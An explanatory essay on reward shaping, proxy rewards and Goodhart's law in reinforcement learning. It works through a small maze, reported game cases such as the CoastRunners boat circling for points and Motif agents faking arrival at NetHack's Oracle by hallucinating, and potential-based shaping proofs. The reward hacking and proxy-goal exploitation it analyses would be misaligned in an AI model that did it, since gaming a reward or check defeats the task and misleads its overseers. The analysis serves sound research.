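# When game agents learn the wrong measure of navigation success: reward shaping, proxy goals and Goodhart's law

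## What does it mean for a reward to track navigation success only in part?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit the method with programs that beat top professionals at board and video games, and with controllers for robots and for balloons that navigate the atmosphere. Even when the task is as easy to state as getting to the exit, an agent can earn a great deal of reward without getting there, partly because of how designers write rewards.

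### A small maze

In a simple example, a corridor forms a square ring around a solid block, with five squares to a side and sixteen in all. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the exit is in the top right corner. A wall closes off the exit's left side, so the agent can enter it only from below. The route that works goes east along the bottom and then north up the right side, taking eight moves. The other route goes north and then east along the top, and reaches a dead end after seven moves, with the exit just behind the wall.

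At each step the agent observes its surroundings and tries to move north, south, east or west. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. The rule it uses to choose its moves is its policy. For a maze this small, the policy could be a table with one entry per square, but agents that play from a screen image usually use a neural network. An episode is one attempt, which here ends when the agent reaches the exit or has made twenty moves. This limit is the episode's horizon, though "horizon" can also mean the number of steps between an agent and its goal. A level is one particular layout of walls, start and exit.

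Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. Its return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the first move, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the eight-move route has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, while an agent that arrives on its eighteenth move gets about 0.17. With γ = 1, both would get 1, so the agent would have no incentive to take the shorter route. Most games involve chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes.

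An untrained agent, moving at random in this maze, reaches the exit within twenty moves in about one episode out of 87. If the corridors are lengthened so that the exit is sixteen moves away and the limit stays at twenty, that rate falls to about one in ten million. Until the agent reaches the exit for the first time, every episode returns 0, so there is no basis in training for preferring one policy to another.

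Researchers call a reward of this kind sparse. According to *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), sparse rewards make learning difficult because they provide few or no differences in reward from which to calculate gradients, the adjustments that improve a policy. The common remedies are reward shaping, in which a designer chooses intermediate steps to reward; intrinsic motivation, in which the agent rewards itself, for example for novelty; and hierarchical methods, which break a long task into shorter ones. The same paper argues against measuring sparsity only by counting non-zero rewards, because it also matters where the rewards fall in relation to the steps the task requires.

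### The true objective and the proxy reward

The true objective is what the designer wants, which here is for the agent to reach the exit. A reward that matches this objective only in part is a proxy reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue that for complex real-world tasks it is often better to think of the reward as a proxy than as the definition of the task. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, but whose designer rewards it for reducing visible clutter. The robot can then earn its reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

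Karwowski and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order, so a proxy can match the true objective even if it assigns different reward values. A proxy that matches only in part puts some policies in the right order, often the weak ones from early training, and others in the wrong order.

By this test, even a plain reward for arrival can fall short. Suppose one policy reaches the exit in eight moves in 60 percent of a set of mazes and never arrives in the rest, while a second policy always arrives but needs fourteen moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the faster policy has an expected return of 0.29 and the more reliable one 0.25, so training favours the faster policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 0.56 for the faster policy and 0.88 for the more reliable one, so training favours the one that always arrives. A designer who cares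 only about arrival therefore has to consider the discount factor as well as the reward, especially when goals are far away.

Four proxies are common in navigation.

- Distance to the goal. The agent earns more for being nearer, or for getting nearer. The designer can compute this from coordinates, and it gives a signal at every step. But coordinates ignore walls. The dead end in the small maze is one square from the exit on the map and fifteen moves away on foot.
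- Points along the way. The agent earns something for passing chosen places, such as the bottom right corner. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* analyses the case in which the agent can visit each such point only once per episode. There the added rewards make it much cheaper to compute a policy that reaches the goal, but where several routes exist the agent may miss the shortest. The once-only condition matters, since a point that pays on every visit also pays for walking back and forth across it.
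- New places seen. The agent earns a bonus for each square it enters for the first time, which draws a beginner away from the start. Arrival, however, ends the episode and with it the chance of further bonuses. The direct route in the small maze takes in eight new squares. An agent that first goes six squares up the wrong corridor, turns round and then walks to the exit takes in fourteen, and arrives on its twentieth and last move. If it goes one square farther before turning, it runs out of time.
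- An automatic check that the agent has arrived. A program compares the agent's position with stored coordinates, or its view with a picture of the exit. This proxy is the easiest to mistake for the true objective. If the check accepts any position within one square of the exit, it also accepts the dead end behind the wall.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these mismatches is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy and is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1971, UK authorities changed how they managed money and credit, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart called the experience that followed troublesome. According to his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each naturally picked the measure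 of money that had until then kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart himself described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

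Karwowski and colleagues restate Goodhart's law for reinforcement learning. Training on a proxy at first improves performance on the true objective, but past some point the correlation between the two fails and further training makes performance worse. This predicts the rise and fall in performance but does not explain why the correlation fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their notation, G is the goal and M is the measure that stands in for it. Someone selects the states of the world in which M is high.

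Noise alone can cause regressional Goodhart, where M = G + error. Suppose a designer has saved several hundred versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score in twenty test mazes. That version is probably good, but it probably also had easy mazes. If skill and luck both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then when a version scores two points above the mean, its skill is on average only one point above the mean. It is still the best choice available, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normal errors produce only a very weak effect, but that errors with a heavier tail than the goal's can make M and G negatively correlated among the highest scores. In a game, a rare glitch worth thousands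 of points would be such an error, since agents that found it would fill the top of the ranking.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M outside the range in which people observed its relation to G. Suppose the agent in the small maze receives a reward after every move equal to eight points minus its distance from the exit, ignoring walls. Beginners that collect more reward have usually strayed farther from the start, so among them higher reward goes with more arrivals. The direct route earns 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 points before discounting and ends the episode. An agent that walks to the dead end and waits there for the remaining thirteen moves earns 119. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger, with no warning in ordinary runs.

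Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with a goal but doesn't cause it, and someone then acts on the measure directly. For example, agents that reach the exit bump into few walls, because knowing the corridors leads to both results. A designer who therefore rewards agents for not bumping into walls may get one that stands still and never reaches the exit.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In a multiplayer game, a rival that knows the agent follows exit signs could put up false ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects" in this category, named after the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In such cases, the other agent is the one the reward is meant to motivate.

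The regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law all apply to an agent that learns alone in a maze. Selecting policies by their score is enough to produce the first two, and the causal variant can arise because a policy acts on its surroundings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, predicts that the causal variant will look much like the regressional one in its measurements. It sets the adversarial variant aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but warns that stronger models may do so.

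The maze agent could be called a cobra breeder, since it responds to a reward that someone else designed, but the label matters little. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart, and a maze agent has no earlier goal that could conflict with the designer's. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. Goodhart's account supports the second criticism, since he stresses that people have reason to change their behaviour when an authority tries to control them.

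### Three causes of failure when the exit moves

Goodhart's law concerns rewards that are wrong in some respect, but an agent can also miss the exit when the reward is right. The two failures may look alike to an observer. Suppose the exit stayed in the top right corner throughout training, and the agent learned to reach it in eight moves every time. The designer then moves the exit to the old dead end, which is seven moves from the start by the other corridor, and leaves the walls unchanged.

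The reward may be wrong. Suppose the exit has moved from the top right corner, but an automatic check still gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent stands on the old coordinates. The agent walks east and north as before, stops in the corner and receives the reward. Its return is still 0.48, but it has not reached the exit. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but does poorly on the true objective.

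Or the agent may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In this case, the check uses the exit's current position, even after the exit moves. But "go to the exit" and "go to the top right corner" earned the same reward during training, and the agent may have learned to go to the corner. It takes the same eight steps as the agent with the outdated check, but this time earns nothing. The corner is a proxy goal, and when an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue such a goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

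The remaining possibility is a capability failure, in which the agent has too little skill. The reward is correct, and the agent sets off towards the new exit, north along the left-hand side. But in training it practised only the turn from east to north, at the bottom right. At the top left corner it has to turn from north to east, and it keeps pushing north into the wall until its moves run out.

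The record of rewards would distinguish the outdated check from the proxy goal, but a film of the episodes would not, because the agent walks the same path in both cases. The faults also need different repairs. More training with the exit in its new place does not help the agent with the outdated check, because it still receives full reward in the corner. The agent with the proxy goal now receives no reward for walking to the corner, so training can correct it, provided that it sometimes tries the other corridor. The unskilled agent needs practice at the unfamiliar turn. A single agent can have more than one of these faults. For example, a designer may correct the stored coordinates, retrain the agent until it heads for the new exit, and then find it stuck at the top left corner.

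## How have game agents scored well without getting where they were meant to go?

Researchers have reported real cases like the small maze since at least 2016. Agents that raced boats, explored dungeons and crossed simulated homes earned high scores for reasons that had little to do with reaching their destinations. Depending on the case, the flaw could be in the points awarded along the way, a bonus for visiting new places, the check that confirmed arrival, or the simulator itself.

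### Circling in CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a web game in which boats race around a course. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI included it in an internal set of racing games for measuring reinforcement learning systems and used the game's own score as the reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

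The trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, reaching them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally. The 20 percent margin is a poor measure of racing skill, since the human players were presumably racing.

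Players who followed the course hit targets as they made progress. But the targets reappeared and gave points again on every lap, so the agent could keep scoring without advancing along the course. Dharna and colleagues doubt that it would have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, although they came from the game's makers rather than from researchers trying to speed up learning.

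OpenAI did not report fixing the problem, but it proposed three approaches. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge some of its episodes, and the post suggests that very little feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer the usual goal of a race from many similar games. Clark and Amodei warned that with this last approach, an agent trained on games where leaving the road does little harm might assume the same in a setting where the harm is serious.

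### Staying upstairs in NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game that runs in a text terminal. To win, the player must descend through about fifty levels, find an amulet and carry it back to the surface. The dungeon is different in every game, death is final, and a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a NetHack competition open to both trained agents and hand-written bots. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that it drew 631 submissions.

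The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median game score. No entry came close to winning, so median score decided the ranking. Players earn points by killing monsters, collecting gold and descending, and the organisers knew that score tracked progress only loosely. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players, the average score was 6.98 million, but a player can win with 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with as few as possible. The evidence linking high scores to good play therefore came largely from experts, whereas the best entry had a median score of 5,300, less than a thousandth of the experts' average.

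Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there. The organisers' report attributes more of this behaviour to people. Some teams deliberately restricted their agents to the top of the dungeon, and some ended a game once it had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time. Among the eight finalists that Hambro and colleagues analysed, the first and third neural entries show signs of confinement to the first level. The neural network in the first of these had learned only how to fight, from stretches of play with a hostile monster in view, while hand-written rules handled exploration. In that entry, at least, training did not decide where the agent went, so the case is closer to an ordinary cobra effect, in which people respond to an incentive in a way that defeats its purpose.

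Ranking teams by their median score favoured caution. The competition rotated the starting character, and some characters, such as the Tourist and the Healer, are much weaker than others, so a team gained more by keeping its weak characters alive near the surface than by sending a strong one deep. One in twenty of the winning bot's Valkyries, a strong character, scored more than 30,000, but so few high scores hardly move a median. Staying near the surface was also risky, because an agent that does not explore runs out of food, and many of the finalists' characters starved.

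The same score can have the opposite effect under different rules. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on NetHack's score without the competition's ranking. The agent hurried down the stairs because each new level brought points and gold, and it met dangerous monsters before it had the experience to fight them. The camping therefore seems to have come from the combination of the score and the competition rules.

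For future contests, Hambro and colleagues proposed counting achievements along the way, as an existing NetHack tournament does. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) still used game score. It reported median scores 25 percent higher than those of earlier fully neural agents when its agent could learn by playing, and 127 percent higher when its agent learned only from recorded games. These figures do not measure how much farther down the dungeon the agents got.

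### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, the player walks from town to town, builds a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. Because an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it beats even one leader, the programmer Peter Whidden began by rewarding his agent for exploring. He presented the agent in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

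The program stored shrunken images of the screen and compared the current screen with them at every step. If none matched closely enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new image. This got the agent out of its starting room quickly, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where water rippled, flowers moved and other characters wandered about. As Whidden told Dharna and colleagues, the combinations of these movements kept producing new images, which were much easier to collect than images of the next town.

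The reward used new images as a proxy for new places, but animation changed the image even when the agent stayed still. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that seeks out unfamiliar sights and ends up watching random static on a television. Dharna and colleagues attribute Whidden's case to the combination of a novelty reward, random animation, and an agent that works from raw pixels. An agent that registered only "flowers" rather than individual pixels would not have had this problem, though it might have found another source of endless novelty in its simplified view.

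Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a larger difference before an image counted as new. The agent then stopped getting repeated rewards from the animations and began to explore the rest of the map. But a stricter threshold may also leave the agent unrewarded for reaching a new place that looks much like an old one.

Novelty rewards can help agents explore far when new sights usually mean new places. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes a version called random network distillation. One neural network keeps fixed random settings, and a second learns to predict its output for the screens the agent visits. The agent gets more reward when the prediction is poor, which indicates an unfamiliar screen. An agent with this bonus exceeded average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, and in some runs it found all 24 rooms of the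 first level.

After 50,000 hours of training, Whidden's agent could defeat the first gym leader but could not find its way through Mt. Moon, the cave on the way to the second, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*. A later agent, described in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), got through the cave and completed Cerulean City, the town beyond it. In experiments that varied its training, some agents still exploited particular shaping rewards.

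### Hallucinating the Oracle

An obvious way to avoid such distractions is to reward only arrival. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment, the software through which agents play the game, gives the agent 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. The Oracle is a character who lives several levels down in one branch of the dungeon. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without demonstrations by human players.

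Their own method, Motif, adds a second reward that draws on what a language model knows about the game. NetHack shows a short message on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, for example when a door opens or a monster dies. The researchers collected screens from agents at many stages of training and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair they asked Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which message suggested better play, with "neither" as a permitted answer. They then trained a small network to give each message a number, r, so that the numbers would reproduce the language model's choices:

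P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If r is one point higher for message a than for message b, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the language model prefers a.

Before using these numbers as rewards, the researchers rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set the lower half to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode, so the reward for a second appearance was an eighth of the reward for the first. Without that division, agents training for game score endlessly tried to handle objects that their set of actions did not let them use.

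The agent's total reward was 0.1 times the message reward plus 10 times the task reward. The messages gave the agent something to learn from early on, but finding the Oracle brought by far the largest reward. It was worth 500 before discounting, as much as 5,000 first-time messages that each scored one standard deviation above average.

With both rewards, agents completed the task in about 30 percent of episodes according to the 2023 paper, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. When the researchers looked at how, they found the agents almost never went past the first level.

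The agents had learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until they met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. A hallucinating agent approached another monster and stayed beside it without fighting, even if attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The software then detected an Oracle next to the agent and marked the task complete.

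The check had counted the agent as having reached the Oracle if she appeared. That works for a player who is not hallucinating, since a player can see the Oracle only by travelling to where she lives.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found this trick, and neither reward seemed harmful by itself. The message reward even made agents behave more like human players in some respects. Agents trained for game score killed their own pet in 99 percent of games, because the game gives points for it, while those trained on the message reward did so in 33 percent. Klissarov and colleagues call the failure "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to bad behaviour together.

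The name fits what they observed, but it overstates the role of combining the two rewards. Agents could always have earned the task reward by hallucinating an Oracle. The reward looked sound because earlier agents could not survive long enough, or act deliberately enough, to do this. The message reward taught the necessary skills, as the researchers say, and it may have encouraged one of them quite directly, since two of the messages with the highest rewards were prompts asking whether the player wanted to eat a corpse. The researchers had also altered the software so that agents could eat items they were carrying, which a flaw had mostly prevented. This change may not have mattered, because the agents ate the mould where they had killed it.

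A small change to Llama 2's instructions made the trick disappear. The judgement required was much the same, but the new wording replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and included a request for the model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place and still rewarded hallucinations. Someone who had tried only the second wording would have seen agents behave as intended and had no reason to suspect the check.

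To fix this, Klissarov and colleagues required the agent to stand beside the Oracle without hallucinating. Agents with both rewards could still complete this version, though less often. The researchers suggest that naming the correct dungeon branch in Llama 2's instructions could raise the success rate.

### Sliding along walls

A simulated robot can also meet every test for reaching its goal by taking a route that no real robot could follow. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found this in Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings, and reported it in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. The agent starts in an unfamiliar place and receives the distance and direction of a goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

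The agents learned to do well on a measure called success weighted by path length. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. An agent that walks ten metres when the shortest route is eight scores 0.8.

In the Habitat simulator, an agent that walked into a wall slid along it. Many video games do the same to make control smoother for human players. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even if that line passed through a wall. Agents learned to press against obstacles and slide around them, and their measured routes could be shorter than the shortest route actually possible. The robot in the study could not slide this way because its bump sensors made it stop on contact.

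To find out how much this mattered, the researchers scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and tested nine trained models in both the room and its simulated copy, for 810 runs in total. Under the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, which allowed sliding, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for the path-weighted measure. Eight of the nine models succeeded almost every time in simulation, so simulated success rates could hardly separate good models from bad ones.

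The researchers then tried 22 settings of the simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation rose most with no sliding and no random error, to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path-weighted measure. The contest settings also had no random error, so all of the improvement came from turning sliding off. The new figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the setting that best fitted these nine models in this one room.

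Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their laboratory results are milder. With the real robot, the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the path-weighted measure, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. Those six had also trained with random movement errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. The damage is easier to see in simulated homes and offices, where switching sliding off lowered the scores of the three models by 0.24 to 0.31 and those of the other six by 0.09 to 0.25.

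Repairing the simulator fixed this problem without any need to change the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. The agent found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, but these would not have helped it in the real game.

Developers of newer simulators also compare their results with real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects. But a simulator that is reliable for grasping can still have walls that agents can exploit.

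### How common are these failures?

These cases show in some detail how such failures happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, choosing cases in which AI systems had surprised the people who built them. Scientists recounted 16 first-hand for the collection, and the rest came from papers, interviews and other public accounts. Nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Choosing surprising cases could make failures seem more common than they are, but the collection could also understate them because it leaves out exploits that nobody noticed.

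Two of the eight finalists in a NetHack contest showed signs of staying on the first level, and one of two instruction wordings tested on a task in the Motif experiments led to hallucination. These counts are small and come from one contest and one task, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions in other games.

Details can also change as people retell a story. Some teams in the NetHack contest deliberately kept their agents on the upper levels, but in the retelling the agents had learned to camp there.

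Calculating a usable failure rate would require a fixed set of tasks, a record of every run, and a test of arrival without the reward's weakness. The original Oracle task lacked such a test, and its published success rate counted hallucinations as arrivals.

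## Which added rewards change the best route?

In an early case of shaping gone wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their explanation that they had not punished the agent for riding away. On each lap it collected reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding back.

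### Going back and forth

The problem can occur even in a straight corridor. Suppose the goal is five steps away, reaching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The designer adds 1 for every step toward the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away. Without discounting, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns 5 + 10 = 15. An agent that steps forward and back until time runs out takes 50 steps forward and earns 50. A loop like this, which returns the agent to where it began with more reward, is a reward cycle.

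Making the goal more valuable only partly helps. If the goal is worth more than 45 points, walking straight to it earns more than shuttling for the whole episode. But an agent that can tell how much time is left can earn even more by shuttling first and reaching the goal on step 99. By then it has taken 52 steps forward and 47 back, so it has earned 47 points more than by walking straight there, whatever the goal is worth.

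Discounting can remove the problem because it shrinks the reward from later trips. With a discount factor of 0.9, the straight walk returns 10.7 and endless shuttling returns 5.3, so the bonus does not change the best route. With a factor of 0.99, the walk returns 14.5 and shuttling returns 31.9. Designers tend to need a factor close to 1 when the goal is far away, because otherwise the goal is worth almost nothing at the start of the route, and shuttling returns more under these conditions.

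Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a one-sided bonus of this kind in a small grid world. The start and goal were in opposite corners, separated by a line of wall or lava with a single gap, and the agent saw only a small area around itself. It received a reward of slightly less than 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus for any reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs. They went round in loops, and in episodes that ran out of time they collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, compared with the total of 1 that a direct walk would have collected.

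### Waiting beside the goal

A designer might reward the agent for being close to the goal instead of for getting closer. Suppose that after each step in the corridor, the agent receives five points minus its distance from the goal. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 in bonuses and 10 for reaching the goal, for a total of 25. An agent that stops one step short earns 10 on the way and 4 on each of the remaining 96 steps, for a total of 394. A penalty for moving away would not help, because the agent never moves away.

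Now suppose the designer subtracts 5 from the added reward at every step, so that the agent loses one point per step for each step of distance from the goal. The straight walk returns 0 and waiting returns −106. The constant matters because it is subtracted five times on the walk and a hundred times during the wait. But this version can favor the wrong route when the goal is farther away. From ten steps away, the walk would return −35, while jumping into a pit beside the start would end the episode with a return of about −10.

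*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 paper on rewards written by language models, explains that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or late finishing. A bonus given only once cannot build up, but it can still change which route is best. In the corridor without discounting, a single point for visiting a square behind the start would send the agent there first.

### A bonus that cancels out

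Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids all of this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which in the corridor is just the agent's square. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the bonus is

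F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Ng and colleagues proved that the policies that are optimal with this bonus are exactly those that are optimal without it, for any choice of Φ.

One way to see why is to add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

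Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain in the sum. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0, so the last term vanishes if the potentials are bounded. Either way, the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy that begins in the same state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

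In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, which is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, each step towards the goal adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1. Walking straight to the goal still gives a total of 15, but a hundred steps of walking back and forth now give 0.

Discounting can give an agent a positive bonus even when it makes no progress. With a factor of 0.9, the first step forward earns 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4 and the step back loses 0.5, so the round trip yields a net gain. Even standing still at the start earns 0.5 per step. Loops can therefore collect reward under such a bonus, contrary to a common statement that Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But no policy gains by looping, since the discounted total over the episode does not depend on the route.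 Here an agent collects 5 in discounted bonuses, to within a thousandth of a point, whether it stands still for 100 steps, shuttles back and forth for as long, or walks to the goal. Only the agent that reaches the goal also gets the discounted 6.6 for arriving, which is the same advantage it had without the bonus.

The bonus preserves the ranking given by the task's own reward, so it also preserves any fault in that reward. *medR* (2026), a paper on learning medical treatment policies, notes that the theorem is useful only if the original reward already defines ideal behaviour. The original reward in that case was based on patients' deaths. In CoastRunners, the game's own score rewarded circling, so a bonus of this form would have left circling just as attractive.

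### What happens with any other bonus

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus for moving between states does not have the potential-based form, it makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the bonuses are not differences in potential, at least two routes with the same start and end have different total bonuses. Suppose the longer route's total is one point higher. In an environment where that route is truly worse by half a point, the bonus makes it score half a point better.

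Klassen gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and each step towards the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward and a step back would total −2 without the bonus, but they total 1 with it. If a step back also loses 3, as it would with a potential-based bonus, the total is −2 again.

The converse shows only that a bonus that is not potential-based can change the best route in some environment, not that it does so in every environment. The one-sided bonus in the corridor, for example, was harmless with a discount factor of 0.9. Bahrpeyma warns against concluding that every useful bonus must be potential-based, and describes recent methods by Forbes and colleagues that try to make exploration bonuses safe by other means.

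One of these methods, Generalized Reward Matching (2024), subtracts every bonus, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. Bonuses can still draw the agent towards unfamiliar places early on, but they add nothing to its total discounted reward for the episode. The deduction at each step may depend only on bonuses the agent has already received, and the method works only for tasks with a definite end. A 2025 method also works for tasks without a definite end. It uses the agent's current estimates of how good each action is for the real task, and adjusts the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. On Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Its guarantee depends on training eventually settling on stable policies, which a designer cannot assume.

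### How the episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where the episode stops. Bahrpeyma notes that the original theorem was about discounted tasks that continue indefinitely, and that later work added the usual rule for episodes, which gives every state that ends the task a potential of 0. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the goal's potential is already 0. A time limit is harder to handle because it can stop the agent anywhere.

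In the same corridor, without discounting, the bonus can reverse the ranking of two unreliable policies. The first reaches the goal in a fifth of episodes and is back at the start when time runs out in the rest. The second always stops one step short of the goal. From the task reward alone, the first has an expected return of 2 and the second has 0. With the bonus, the first gets 15 in a fifth of episodes and 0 in the rest, an average of 3, while the second gets 4 every time. The designer can prevent this reversal by treating the potential as 0 when time runs out, wherever the agent is. Both policies then collect 5 in bonuses in every episode, and the first policy's expected return is again 2 higher than the second's.

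Discounting shrinks the leftover term. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so the term was at most about 4 percent of the largest potential. With the same discount factor and a limit of 100 steps, it could be as much as 37 percent.

Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode can give an agent a larger immediate bonus for dying than for moving towards the goal. In the lava version of the grid world, the potential ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode. Halfway along, the best step towards the goal earned a bonus of about 0.12 with straight-line distance, while a step into lava raised the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earned 0.5. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so reaching the goal was better only because it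 had its own reward. An agent that has never reached the goal has not yet learned that it is the better outcome.

During the first 500,000 steps of training with the wider of two fields of view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 percent with a potential based on the shortest path around the lava, and 53.3 percent with the straight-line potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar attribute the extra deaths to the reward for ending the episode. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both potentials included such a reward and their death rates were far apart. The straight-line potential also rewarded steps that led up to the lava where there was no gap, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

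### Potentials that change during training

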